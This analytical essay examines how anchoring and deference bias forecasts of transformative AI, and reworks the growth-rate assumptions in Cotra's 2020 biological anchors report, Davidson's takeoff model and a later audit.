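Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation was insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the number they have and move towards a plausible answer, but stop too soon. The starting number can be one they produced themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little, since the correct answer is 40,320.

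This explanation implies that people's thinking moves in one direction, away from the anchor, but the later paper *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence of such movement.

Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler instead attributed anchoring to selective recall. To decide whether a number could be right, people look for reasons why it might be, and those reasons are still on their minds when they give their own estimate. Someone asked whether transformative AI might take until 2050 may think of driverless cars that arrived years late. Asked about 2030, the same person might think of AI exam scores that rose faster than expected. Bahník (2021) reported evidence against this explanation too, finding that anchors did not activate examples associated with the anchors' values.

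A third possibility is that anchoring is a sensible way to save effort. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues argued that each step away from a starting number takes time and improves the answer by less than the step before, so a reasonable person stops while some error remains. On this view people should anchor less when accuracy matters more to them. Schley and Weingarten's finding about incentives fits that prediction, though the original experiment with payments does not.

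These explanations suggest different remedies for an AI forecaster. If she adjusts too little, or stops early to save effort, she should spend longer on the question. If she mainly recalls evidence that supports the date she started with, more time may only produce more reasons for that date, and she should instead list reasons for a very different one. Making that list takes little effort and is worth doing even if psychologists never settle which explanation is right.

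### Whether expertise protects

Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents and students tour a real house and estimate its value. Everyone received the same information pack except for the asking price. Both groups gave higher valuations when the asking price was higher. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman put the anchoring index at 41% for the agents and 48% for the students, so expertise reduced anchoring only slightly. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports a later experiment of the same type, in which the index for professional agents was 67%.

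Outside the laboratory, an asking price is evidence of a house's value, since the seller may know about a damp cellar or a new roof. It was therefore reasonable for the agents to give it some weight, and they couldn't have known that the experimenters had made it up. But the agents said they had ignored the price, and if they had been weighing it as evidence, they should have been able to say so.

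According to Palo Alto University's summary of a meta-analysis, legal decision-makers also anchor on prominent numbers when they set damages or prison terms, though how much depends on the situation. In a large online experiment on predictions of future events, Yasseri found that people with good past performance were as susceptible to anchoring as everyone else.

The closest parallel to AI forecasters may be the professionals who predict monthly economic figures, because they publish numbers, follow the news closely and soon find out whether they were right. Campbell and Sharpe (2007) found that their consensus forecasts from 1990 to 2006 were biased towards the previous months' figures. If the last report showed 100,000 new jobs and the evidence now points to 200,000, a consensus with this bias might be 180,000, and anyone who knew about the bias could predict the error. Investors apparently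 did predict it, since bond yields responded only to the part of each surprise that the bias couldn't explain.

This study used historical records, so it can't isolate the cause as an experiment could. In the published version, Campbell and Sharpe say that forecasters' strategic incentives could produce the same pattern. A forecaster who is wrong after moving far from the last figure looks worse than one who is wrong along with everyone else. AI researchers who publish timelines also have reputations to protect, but they don't get the monthly correction that these forecasters get.

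### Other people's estimates and one's own

Research on advice seems at first to contradict all this. In a typical experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final answer. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance she moves:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000) ran experiments like this with questions about the dates of historical events, and found that people gave their own opinion much more weight than the adviser's. Across this literature, the weight of advice averages roughly 30%. It should be 50% if the two people are equally well informed and make unrelated errors. A forecaster whose estimate is 2035 and who reads an estimate of 2050 would typically move to 2039 or 2040, while equal weights would give 2042 or 2043.

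Giving good advice 30% weight instead of 50% does little harm. If a researcher and the report she reads are each typically wrong by ten years, weighting them equally gives a typical error of 7.1 years, and giving the report 30% weight gives 7.6. If she ignores the report, her typical error remains ten years. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2009) showed that the average weight obscures differences between people. Many participants kept their first answer unchanged, while others averaged the two answers or switched to the adviser's.

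People may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own view and can't see the adviser's. Exchanging reasons doesn't always help. In a tournament reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially moved the other. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger described a common exchange in which one participant would cite a philosopher's estimate of a risk and a superforecaster would dismiss it as "just an opinion that you're deferring to". That reply is fair if the philosopher has no special knowledge of the subject, but it isn't a good reason to dismiss every estimate by someone else.

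Studies find that people rely too heavily on a wheel of fortune and too lightly on an adviser, partly because anchoring researchers and advice researchers judge people by different standards. A random number should get no weight, so an index of 36% is far too high, while a competent adviser may deserve half the weight, so 30% is too low. The weaker results for random numbers show that people do distinguish between good and bad sources, but apparently not sharply enough.

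The order of events also matters. People in anchoring experiments see the outside number before they have formed an answer, while people in advice experiments already have an answer, which can itself act as the anchor. If this is right, a person could make both mistakes about AI. Someone with no view in 2020 might have read Cotra's report and settled too close to 2050. By 2026 she would have thought of that date as her own opinion and discounted newer estimates that disagreed with it.

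A forecaster's own best guess can also make her too confident. Tversky and Kahneman discussed studies in which people gave a range they were 98% sure contained a quantity's true value. The truth fell outside the range about 30% of the time. They attributed this to people starting from a best guess and not moving far enough from it in either direction. An AI forecaster who decides on 2040 first and then adds 10% and 90% dates may put all three too close together. Outcomes would then fall outside her ranges more than 20% of the time, even if her medians were sensible.

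Writing down in advance how one would respond to events ought to help, and Philip Tetlock tested this with political experts, as he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked them how confident they were in their own view of a situation, and how likely various outcomes would be if that view was right and if a rival view was right. Those answers are enough to calculate, using Bayes' rule, how much each outcome should change an expert's confidence.

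When Tetlock went back to the experts after the outcomes were known, those whose predictions had failed had lowered their confidence much less than their own earlier answers required. They argued that the predicted event had almost happened, that something unforeseeable had intervened, or that they were right about everything except the timing. The timing defence is a concern for anyone who studies AI timelines, because a forecaster who predicted AGI by 2025 can say that it is merely late, and one who predicted steady slow progress can say that a slowdown is still coming.

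Tetlock's political experts moved too little, while forecasters of geopolitical events moved too much by Augenblick and Rabin's test. These findings are compatible because the forecasters were adjusting probabilities for specific events, while the experts were deciding whether to give up a view of how the world works. A person can change her probability for next month's benchmark score every week and still resist changing her general view of AI progress. If AI forecasters behave like both groups, their revisions to short-range forecasts will be a poor guide to how readily they revise long-range ones.

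### Wording in surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can influence answers without mentioning anyone's estimate. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance of some milestone by 2045. We could ask her for the year by which the chance reaches 50%, or for the chance that it happens by 2045. Logically these are the same question, but people answer them differently.

Tversky and Kahneman showed this with 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. They asked one group for values at odds of 9 to 1, such as a distance that the true one was nine times as likely to fall below as above. They then gave that group's median answers to a second group and asked for the odds. The second group should have said 9 to 1 again, but its median was 3 to 1. A person asked for a value starts from her best guess and doesn't move far enough from it, whereas a person asked for odds may start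 from 50–50 and stay too close to it. Neither wording produced accurate probabilities. Events to which the first group gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. The second group was too cautious, giving an average of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time.

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each AI researcher to one of two question styles. Half the respondents saw fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave a number of years for each. The other half saw fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave probabilities. The combined forecast gave an even chance of HLMI in 17 years (about 2040) with fixed probabilities, and in 34 years (about 2057) with fixed years. The headline date of 2047 blends the two. The 17-year gap between the wordings is larger than the 13-year shift in the blended date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

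Tversky and Kahneman's explanation covers only part of this. A pull towards even odds would lower people's probabilities for distant years but raise them for near ones, so it should spread a forecast out more than delay it. The fixed years may also act as anchors, since a question that mentions "50 years" suggests that 50 years is a reasonable timescale to consider. A survey could test this by offering some respondents 5, 10 and 25 years instead.

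The effect doesn't appear in every survey. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI systems would have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from a point of view of their own. They used both fixed-year and fixed-probability questions and found no significant difference between the two. This is more surprising because respondents given fixed probabilities couldn't answer "never", which should have made their dates earlier. The two surveys differ in too many ways to show why only one found a gap, but we shouldn't assume that fixed years always add 17 years to a forecast.

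The largest wording gap is between HLMI and full automation of labour (FAOL). Grace and colleagues found that respondents put FAOL more than sixty years later than HLMI in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the gap isn't specific to one sample. The two questions differ in more than their definitions. Respondents were told to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption only in the HLMI question. Before the FAOL question, they forecast when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then thought of an occupation that would be among the last automated and forecast a date for that too.

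That preparation may explain much of the gap. Someone who has just decided that machines won't replace priests until 2110 can hardly say that they will replace everyone by 2050. The HLMI question has no such step, so a respondent may picture a typical task and forget the hardest ones. Tversky and Kahneman described a similar mistake, in which people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, over a single draw with a 50% chance. They seemed to start from the 90% and adjust too little for the need to succeed every time. Respondents may do the same with "every task", so the HLMI date may be too early even if the FAOL date is also too late. A survey could test this by asking a random half of its respondents to name the last task to be automated, and estimate when that will happen, before they answer the HLMI question. At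 present the questions differ in several ways at once, and nobody can say how many years each difference contributes.

### Example odds and the risk of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much bigger effect when it asked the public about human extinction. Karger told 80,000 Hours that several hundred people recruited online gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers then gave the same people a list of events with known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for a "1 in X" answer. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

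Most people have little sense of the difference between 2% and one in a million, so the examples may have helped them express what they already believed. Karger demonstrated this on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. She first put an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

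But the examples may also have worked as anchors. When the researchers removed the lowest odds from the list, several people chose the lowest that remained. They may have been trying to say "very unlikely" with whatever number was available. The original comparison also changed two things at once, giving people examples and switching them from percentages to odds. As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters, whose answers may change less if they already hold considered views.

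Effects this large are unlikely for median dates, because everyone is familiar with a 50% chance. They are more plausible at the edges of a timeline, where a forecaster has to decide whether the chance of AGI next year is 1% or 0.01%.

### Testing a published timeline directly

Wording experiments show that survey answers depend partly on the question. They don't show that researchers anchor on published reports, because neither group of respondents sees a report. Someone whose forecast moves by 17 years when the question changes might be easily swayed by a published date, or might ignore it. The classic anchoring experiments do show people a number, but usually without supporting arguments.

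None of these experiments randomly showed a published timeline to some AI researchers and withheld it from others. Unless someone has run such a trial elsewhere, no one has measured how much Cotra's 2050 estimate influenced the people who read it. Studies of persuasion about AI risk come somewhat closer. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion about a book on AI and human extinction. But their questions were about risk, and they compared the audience's answers with its own earlier ones, so the study can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being asked twice.

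A proper test would randomly assign researchers to three groups. One would read a report's arguments and its forecast date, another the same arguments with the date removed, and a third nothing. If the first two groups gave different dates, the printed date would have had an effect beyond the arguments. That wouldn't prove that readers had made a mistake, since a date can summarise calculations they have no time to redo. The experimenters could then correct one of the report's inputs and see whether readers who said they had relied on the calculation changed their dates.

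## The 2020 biological anchors report: how it reached 2050

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released her report as a draft in September 2020. In the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that her estimates were "very much in flux" and that she hadn't pinned down many of the inputs. She wanted to know when a developer could first afford the computation to train a transformative model, meaning a single AI system that would count as transformative AI once many copies of it were running.

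That is narrower than asking when transformative AI will arrive. Researchers might find a method that needs less computation, or they might have enough computation and still not know how to use it. But computation is easy to measure, and its price and the amount developers spent on it followed fairly clear trends. Cotra could therefore estimate separately how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020 and when someone would be able to pay for it.

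### How much computation the training would take

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Nobody knew how much a transformative model would take. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation had gone into producing it.

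The report's "lifetime anchor" is the computation a brain performs between birth and the age of 32. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts this at about 10²⁷ FLOP in its guide to the report, *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022). Cotra thought that was too low, because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts and because the figure implied that AI systems that already existed had a good chance of being transformative. She raised the central estimate to 10²⁸ FLOP and gave this anchor only 5% of her probability.

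At the other extreme, a developer might have to repeat the work of evolution. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time since the first neurons, and that the average one had the computing capacity of a nematode, a tiny worm. These assumptions give a total of about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

She gave most of her probability to three "neural network anchors", which use the brain's speed instead of its history. They assume that a transformative model would have roughly the processing power of a brain, and then work out how much training a model of that size would need:

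$$\text{training FLOP}=\text{FLOP per subjective second}\times\text{horizon length}\times\text{number of examples}$$

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. Larger models need more training examples.

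The effective horizon length is the amount of data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. One sentence may be enough if the task is to answer a true-or-false question about it, but if the task is to run a research project, the developer may have to wait for months of simulated work. Cotra considered short horizons of up to about 17 minutes, medium ones of up to 12 days, and long ones of up to 32 years, all in subjective time. She called the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

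The right horizon length is hard to settle because long tasks often break down into short ones. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives the example of a model that has learned to read a half-finished essay and add a good next sentence. It can write a whole essay by repeating that step, without practising on complete essays. If scientific research breaks down in the same way, the short-horizon anchor is about right; otherwise, training could take a hundred thousand times as much compute.

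The remaining anchor assumes that the model needs only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes, but has to learn over horizons of years. Cotra also set aside 10% of the probability for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

| Anchor | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
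| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | | 10% |

These are Epoch AI's figures. Another summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, but this hardly changes the median. In both versions, the anchors below the medium horizon hold about a third of the probability, and adding the medium horizon brings the total above 50%. The median is therefore around 10³⁴ or 10³⁵ FLOP, about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than GPT-3 used.

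### When someone could afford it

In 2021, according to Karnofsky, training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days or months would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Three trends would make it cheaper or more affordable. Developers spend more on training, chips deliver more computation per dollar, and better algorithms get the same result with less computation. Multiplying the three gives effective compute:

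$$\text{effective compute}=\text{dollars spent}\times\text{FLOP per dollar}\times\text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

A new algorithm that halves the computation needed for some result is worth as much, on this measure, as a doubled budget.

Cotra expected spending to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She based the limit on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also expected algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

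With these inputs the model gave about an 8% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra later recalled a figure of about 15% for 2036. The model's median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid a false impression of precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the next few years, when regulation or some unforeseen obstacle might get in the way, and too low for the distant future, when researchers would probably have found other routes.

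### A simplified version

If effective compute grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the time needed to cross a gap of twelve orders of magnitude is

$$T=\frac{12}{\log_{10} g}$$

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, compares the growth in effective compute that the 2020 report assumed, 3.6-fold a year, with the measured rate of 10.7-fold a year. A trillion-fold increase would take 21.6 years at the assumed rate and 11.7 years at the measured one.

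The first of those rates, 3.6, seems to be a slip. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the *measured* growth in computation alone, before any improvement in algorithms. Cotra's own inputs after 2025 imply growth of only 2.46-fold a year. Spending doubles every two years, which is a factor of 1.41 a year. Prices halve and algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years, and each of these adds a factor of 1.32 a year. At the combined rate, crossing twelve orders of magnitude from 2020 takes about 31 years, until 2051, which is almost exactly the full model's median. A rate of 3.6 would have given 2042. Cotra's forecast was therefore further from the measured rate than Alexander's comparison suggests.

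The full model gives a range of dates because it spreads each anchor's requirement over several orders of magnitude. It also varies the growth rate, which is highest before 2025 and falls later in the century as spending reaches its limit and chips stop getting cheaper. At Cotra's rate, the millionfold fall in price takes 50 years. The probability she reserved for requirements above every anchor also helps keep the total for 2100 down to 78%.

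By the same formula, if Cotra's estimate of the requirement was ten times too high, correcting it would bring the date forward by only two and a half years at her growth rate. Replacing her growth rate with the measured one brings the date forward by 19 years, because an error in a growth rate compounds every year. The growth rates affected the date far more than the anchors did, although most of the public argument was about the anchors.

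### Where the growth rate went wrong

Alexander thinks that most of Cotra's assumptions held up well. AI improved mainly through more computation, as she had assumed, and researchers could measure better algorithms as a multiplier on that computation. He judges her forecasts for spending and chip prices to be close to what happened. She left out one source of growth in computation, longer training runs. Her least accurate input was algorithmic efficiency, which she assumed would grow about 30% a year but which tripled each year.

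Cotra wrote in the report that, of its four main components, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who trained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The most recent of the six needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation needed had halved roughly every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year.

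She then lowered this rate. Image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear score, which many researchers were trying to improve directly. No transformative model existed to work on in this way, so improvements would have to carry over from other work. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These were sensible arguments, and she told readers that some of them would prefer to raise the rate instead.

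Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already made the obvious improvements. The most advanced models of any year are at the limit of what is possible, where much more is left to improve. Cotra took a rate from an easy task and then reduced it, even though the task she cared about was harder than any in the study.

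The table applies the simple formula to different combinations of rates, with a twelve-order gap that starts in 2020.

| Yearly growth from spending and chips | Yearly growth from algorithms | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.87 (Cotra) | 1.32 (Cotra) | 31 | 2051 |
| 1.87 (Cotra) | 1.68 (image study, unadjusted) | 24 | 2044 |
| 1.87 (Cotra) | 3.0 (measured) | 16 | 2036 |
| 3.6 (measured) | 1.32 (Cotra) | 18 | 2038 |
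| 3.6 (measured) | 3.0 (measured) | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the estimate for algorithms alone moves the date 15 years, so Alexander is right that this one input made the forecast much less accurate. But correcting the estimate for physical computation alone moves it 13 years. The 13-year figure somewhat overstates Cotra's error, because the table omits the rapid growth she expected until 2025. Still, a developer who followed her forecast would have bought much less computation after 2025 than the trend implied.

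The measured rate of algorithmic progress is disputed. Epoch AI's estimate of threefold growth a year rests on limited data, combines different tests, and can't separate better algorithms from better training data. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at only 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to match an existing level of ability falls 60-fold a year. In the LessWrong discussion of that estimate, one commenter argued that 60 was too high but 3 was too low. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running a model that reaches a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year, but that decline also reflects cheaper hardware and competition between companies.

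With physical computation growing 3.6-fold a year, the low estimate gives a crossing date of 2036, and the high one gives 2025, which has already passed. If 60 is right as a measure of catching up, it can't simply replace the old number in Cotra's model, because either it doesn't apply to the hardest tasks or the requirement is larger than her middle anchor.

### Davidson's model and the audit

Alexander took his comparison from an audit of a later model. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's work in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He kept the three-factor core and added feedback, so that growth in computation depends on how good AI has become, which it doesn't in Cotra's model. Once AI can do a noticeable share of economic work in Davidson's model, investors put in far more money, and AI does some of the research that improves chips and algorithms.

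Davidson measures progress by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily do, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. According to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), his best guess is that AI able to do all of them needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20%. At Cotra's growth rate, that increase would take ten years. In Davidson's model, the median is three years because of the feedback. This is why his model's median date is about ten years earlier than Cotra's, even though effective compute initially grows at nearly the same rate in both models.

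John Crox's audit, *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time* (2025), found that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original settings. Crox multiplies threefold growth in algorithms by four- to fivefold growth in physical computation, for which Alexander's figure is 3.6. He also puts growth in training budgets at about 2.5-fold a year, well above the rate Cotra assumed for the years after 2025. Alexander's praise for her spending forecast therefore seems generous, unless it refers only to the years up to 2025.

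The audit shows that the measured growth rates Crox put into Davidson's model moved the date at which AI could do all economic tasks from 2040, where Crox's version started, to late 2034. Alexander writes that the model gives 2030 with these rates, but reaching 2030 also took a much lower estimate of the effective compute required.

To get that estimate, Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had put six orders of magnitude between AI that can do 1% of tasks and AI that can do all of them, so a system that could do all of them would need roughly 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, compared with Davidson's original figure of 10³⁶. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together gave late 2028.

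Crox then slowed the growth of spending after 2025 to allow for limits on money and energy, and built three scenarios. They reached full automation in 2026 (which now looks wrong), 2027–28 and 2035, and his overall mean was 2030.

The second change is the more debatable one, as he says. His evidence that AI could do 1–10% of research tasks included interviews with researchers and a METR test in which AI systems scored about as well as people who spent four hours on the same problems. Neither measures the share of all research that AI could do. The size of that share has a limited effect on the date, because a tenfold error in the requirement moves it by only about a year when effective compute grows tenfold a year. A mistake about the distance from 1% to 100% could move the date more. Crox's slowest scenario increases that distance from six orders of magnitude to eight.

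### Whether the brain is a useful guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the report in December 2021 in an imagined dialogue. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) summarises his argument that there is no reason to expect the algorithms engineers choose for an AI to be about as efficient as the brain's. On this argument, comparing AI research with evolution is even worse, because scientists and natural selection produce designs in completely different ways.

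In the dialogue, Yudkowsky has Cotra's defenders reply that the model already includes algorithmic progress and isn't very sensitive to it. That is true within the range she considered. If algorithms double in efficiency every two years instead of every three, the simple version gives a date only four years earlier. But the measured rate was far outside that range, so the reply was wrongly reassuring about the input that turned out to matter most.

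Yudkowsky also predicted that the report's date would prove too late. He wrote that two years before the end of the world, someone would publish another biological estimate that put AGI 30 years away. The report's defenders answer that the same method would also have given about 2050 if someone had used it years earlier. If so, the method doesn't always put AGI 30 years away, since in 1990 it would have put it 60 years away. That is a fair answer to the charge that the date keeps receding, but it doesn't show that the date is correct.

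His better reason for expecting an earlier date was that if existing methods wouldn't succeed until the 2050s, many talented people would spend the decades before then looking for faster ones, and some would probably succeed. So AI would arrive before 2050 either because existing methods worked sooner than Cotra thought or because someone replaced them. Alexander thinks existing methods worked sooner. In 2020, anyone could have adjusted the forecast to allow for faster methods, without new data. Cotra herself said that her model gave too little weight to other routes in the long run, though she expected them to matter mainly in later decades.

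Alexander defends the anchors by arguing that the extreme ones cancel out and leave the plausible ones in the middle. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) compares this to a forecast of economic growth whose low end assumes the return of Christ and whose high end assumes the arrival of generous aliens. A prime minister who read that forecast would stop trusting the economist's middle estimates too, even if the two ends cancelled out. Averaging helps when the separate estimates are sound and their errors are random, and the reply argues that a process that produced the nematode calculation can't be trusted to produce sound estimates.

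The median date in Cotra's report depends on how much probability lies on each side of it, so it would stay the same if the evolution anchor were a million times larger. The odd anchors therefore seem to have done little harm to her date. That doesn't show that the brain's processing power was a good guide to the middle of the range, and the evidence that it was is still weak. Progress since 2020 is compatible with her middle anchors, but won't test them properly until developers reach the effective compute those anchors specify.

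The reply also disputes Alexander's claim that no fundamentally new approach has appeared. Since 2024, developers have improved models by letting them work longer on each question, as well as by training them with more computation. The reply estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If much of the recent progress came from the extra thinking time, Cotra's model was measuring the wrong thing. Alexander regards the change as too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. One commenter agreed with him, because long thinking soon costs more than hiring a person. It is probably too early to say who is right, but the dispute affects how to read the corrected model, since a model can give a plausible date even when it leaves out part of what causes progress.

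### Weak inputs and missing uncertainty

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the report's elaborate model essentially rested on one assumption, that chips would keep getting cheaper in line with Moore's Law. After enough decades, even an absurdly large requirement, such as the computation done by all of evolution, becomes affordable, so the model was bound to predict AI this century. Alexander answered that every forecast has background assumptions, and that working out when the computation becomes affordable is useful even if cheaper chips are one of them.

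Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. He added, as a secondary example, that her forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper about image recognition and that she admitted to having done little research on it. Alexander concedes that this example was the important point. Someone who took it seriously wouldn't have known whether algorithms were improving faster or slower than she forecast, so the right response would have been to widen the range of dates and then look for better data.

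Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made a closely related criticism in 2022. Cotra had given a range of probabilities for the computation required, but used fixed values for important quantities such as how fast computation gets cheaper and how fast algorithms improve. He thought this made the model overconfident. If we give equal chances to the three rates of algorithmic progress in the table (1.32, 1.68 and 3.0) and keep Cotra's other growth rates, the median moves from 2051 to 2044, and there is a one-in-three chance of 2036. Making this change in 2020 would have required accepting only that the highest rate was possible, not that it was correct.

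Cotra supplied alternative inputs and a spreadsheet for readers to try their own. But according to Alexander, her alternatives still implied less than a 10% chance of dates as early as today's typical forecast. Later models have dealt with uncertainty about inputs more directly. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, for example, uses a probability distribution for the ultimate limit on algorithmic progress, and gives a range of 26% to 151% for the annual growth in spending on large training runs from 2015 to 2022. Over a decade, spending would grow about tenfold at the low end of that range and about ten-thousandfold at the high end.

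### A bound or a date

Holden Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the report on different grounds, while accepting most of the criticisms. Karnofsky thinks the model is almost certainly wrong to assume that developers will build transformative AI by brute-force training, and probably wrong to assume that computation is the only major obstacle. Unlike a climate model, which includes every major factor that could affect future temperatures, Cotra's model leaves out known factors, so its median isn't the most likely date.

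He used the report to decide which forecasts would be hard to defend. According to the report, a developer could afford nearly any training run that people have imagined needing by 2060. He therefore gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by then, and had trouble understanding estimates below 25% or above 75%. He put the chance at two in three by 2100 and at least 10% by 2036, and could sympathise with estimates for 2036 as high as 40% or 50%, but no higher.

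This is a good use for a model that covers only one route to AI. If that route becomes affordable by some date, other routes can only bring the date forward, provided that computation is the main obstacle. The report is therefore better at limiting how late AI is likely to be than how early. Karnofsky's upper limit on the probability of AI by 2036 needed further support, which he drew from the long-horizon anchor and from doubts that 15 years was long enough to find the right training data. Someone who accepts the corrected date of about 2030 puts that probability well over 50%, outside the limits he thought reasonable. His reading makes 2050 less important, but the old growth rates affected his limits too.

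### Which evidence should have moved the date

The report contained some of the evidence from the start. Taken at face value, the image study gave a crossing date of about 2044. A reader in 2020 who wasn't persuaded by Cotra's reasons for adjusting that result already had grounds to estimate the mid-2040s, and one who thought the rate might be much higher should have given more weight to the 2030s.

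The large models of the next two years were weaker evidence than they seemed. Google's PaLM, from 2022, used about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3. That is roughly 2.8-fold growth a year, which is a little faster than effective compute grows in Cotra's long-run forecast, even before counting better algorithms. But she had expected a rapid increase until 2025, so PaLM was little evidence about growth after that. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra had nonetheless moved her own median to 2040 by August 2022.

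The best evidence was Epoch AI's measurement of algorithmic progress in language models, which appeared between Davidson's report in 2023 and Crox's audit in February 2025. It replaced Cotra's weakest input with data on the kind of system that developers were scaling up. Together with the measured growth in computation, it moves the forecast from the simple version of her model to about 2032 and the forecast from Davidson's model to late 2034. A forecast of 2030 or earlier also requires a judgement about how much research AI could already do. METR's tests from July and November 2024 support that judgement, but people could reasonably disagree about it.

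After February 2025, a forecaster who still said 2050 because of Cotra's method needed a specific reason to reject the new inputs. The obvious reason is a coming slowdown, since budgets can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long once a training run needs data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But the slowdown would have to be severe. In Crox's slowest scenario, yearly growth in computation falls from fourfold to 1.5-fold by the early 2030s, algorithmic progress is half as fast from the start, and the hardest tasks are a hundred times more demanding, yet full automation still arrives around 2035.

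## Who relied on the report: evidence of deference

Cotra didn't want her date to circulate without the reasoning behind it. She told readers of the 2020 draft that it did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view and asked them not to share it widely "in a low bandwidth way". Some readers worked through her spreadsheet and changed its inputs. Others deferred to her, adopting her date because they trusted her judgement, and had no calculation of their own to correct later.

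### The 2022 survey

The best evidence of who deferred to whom comes from two websites where people discuss AI risk, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports an October 2022 survey of 91 of their users. Respondents listed in order up to three people or sources whose timelines they relied on. They could also list themselves if they had an "inside view", meaning a view they had worked out themselves.

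"Myself" and Cotra each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Karnofsky, Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AGI within a few years, were next, each named about twice as often as anyone further down the list. The results changed little when the organisers gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third.

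They then grouped answers that relied on similar assumptions or arguments. Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and "Bioanchors", which some people named instead of its author, formed an Open Philanthropy cluster. Yudkowsky and MIRI formed another, and Kokotajlo was alone in a third. Three of the five most-named people were in the Open Philanthropy cluster, so a respondent who listed three names may have been relying on one line of argument.

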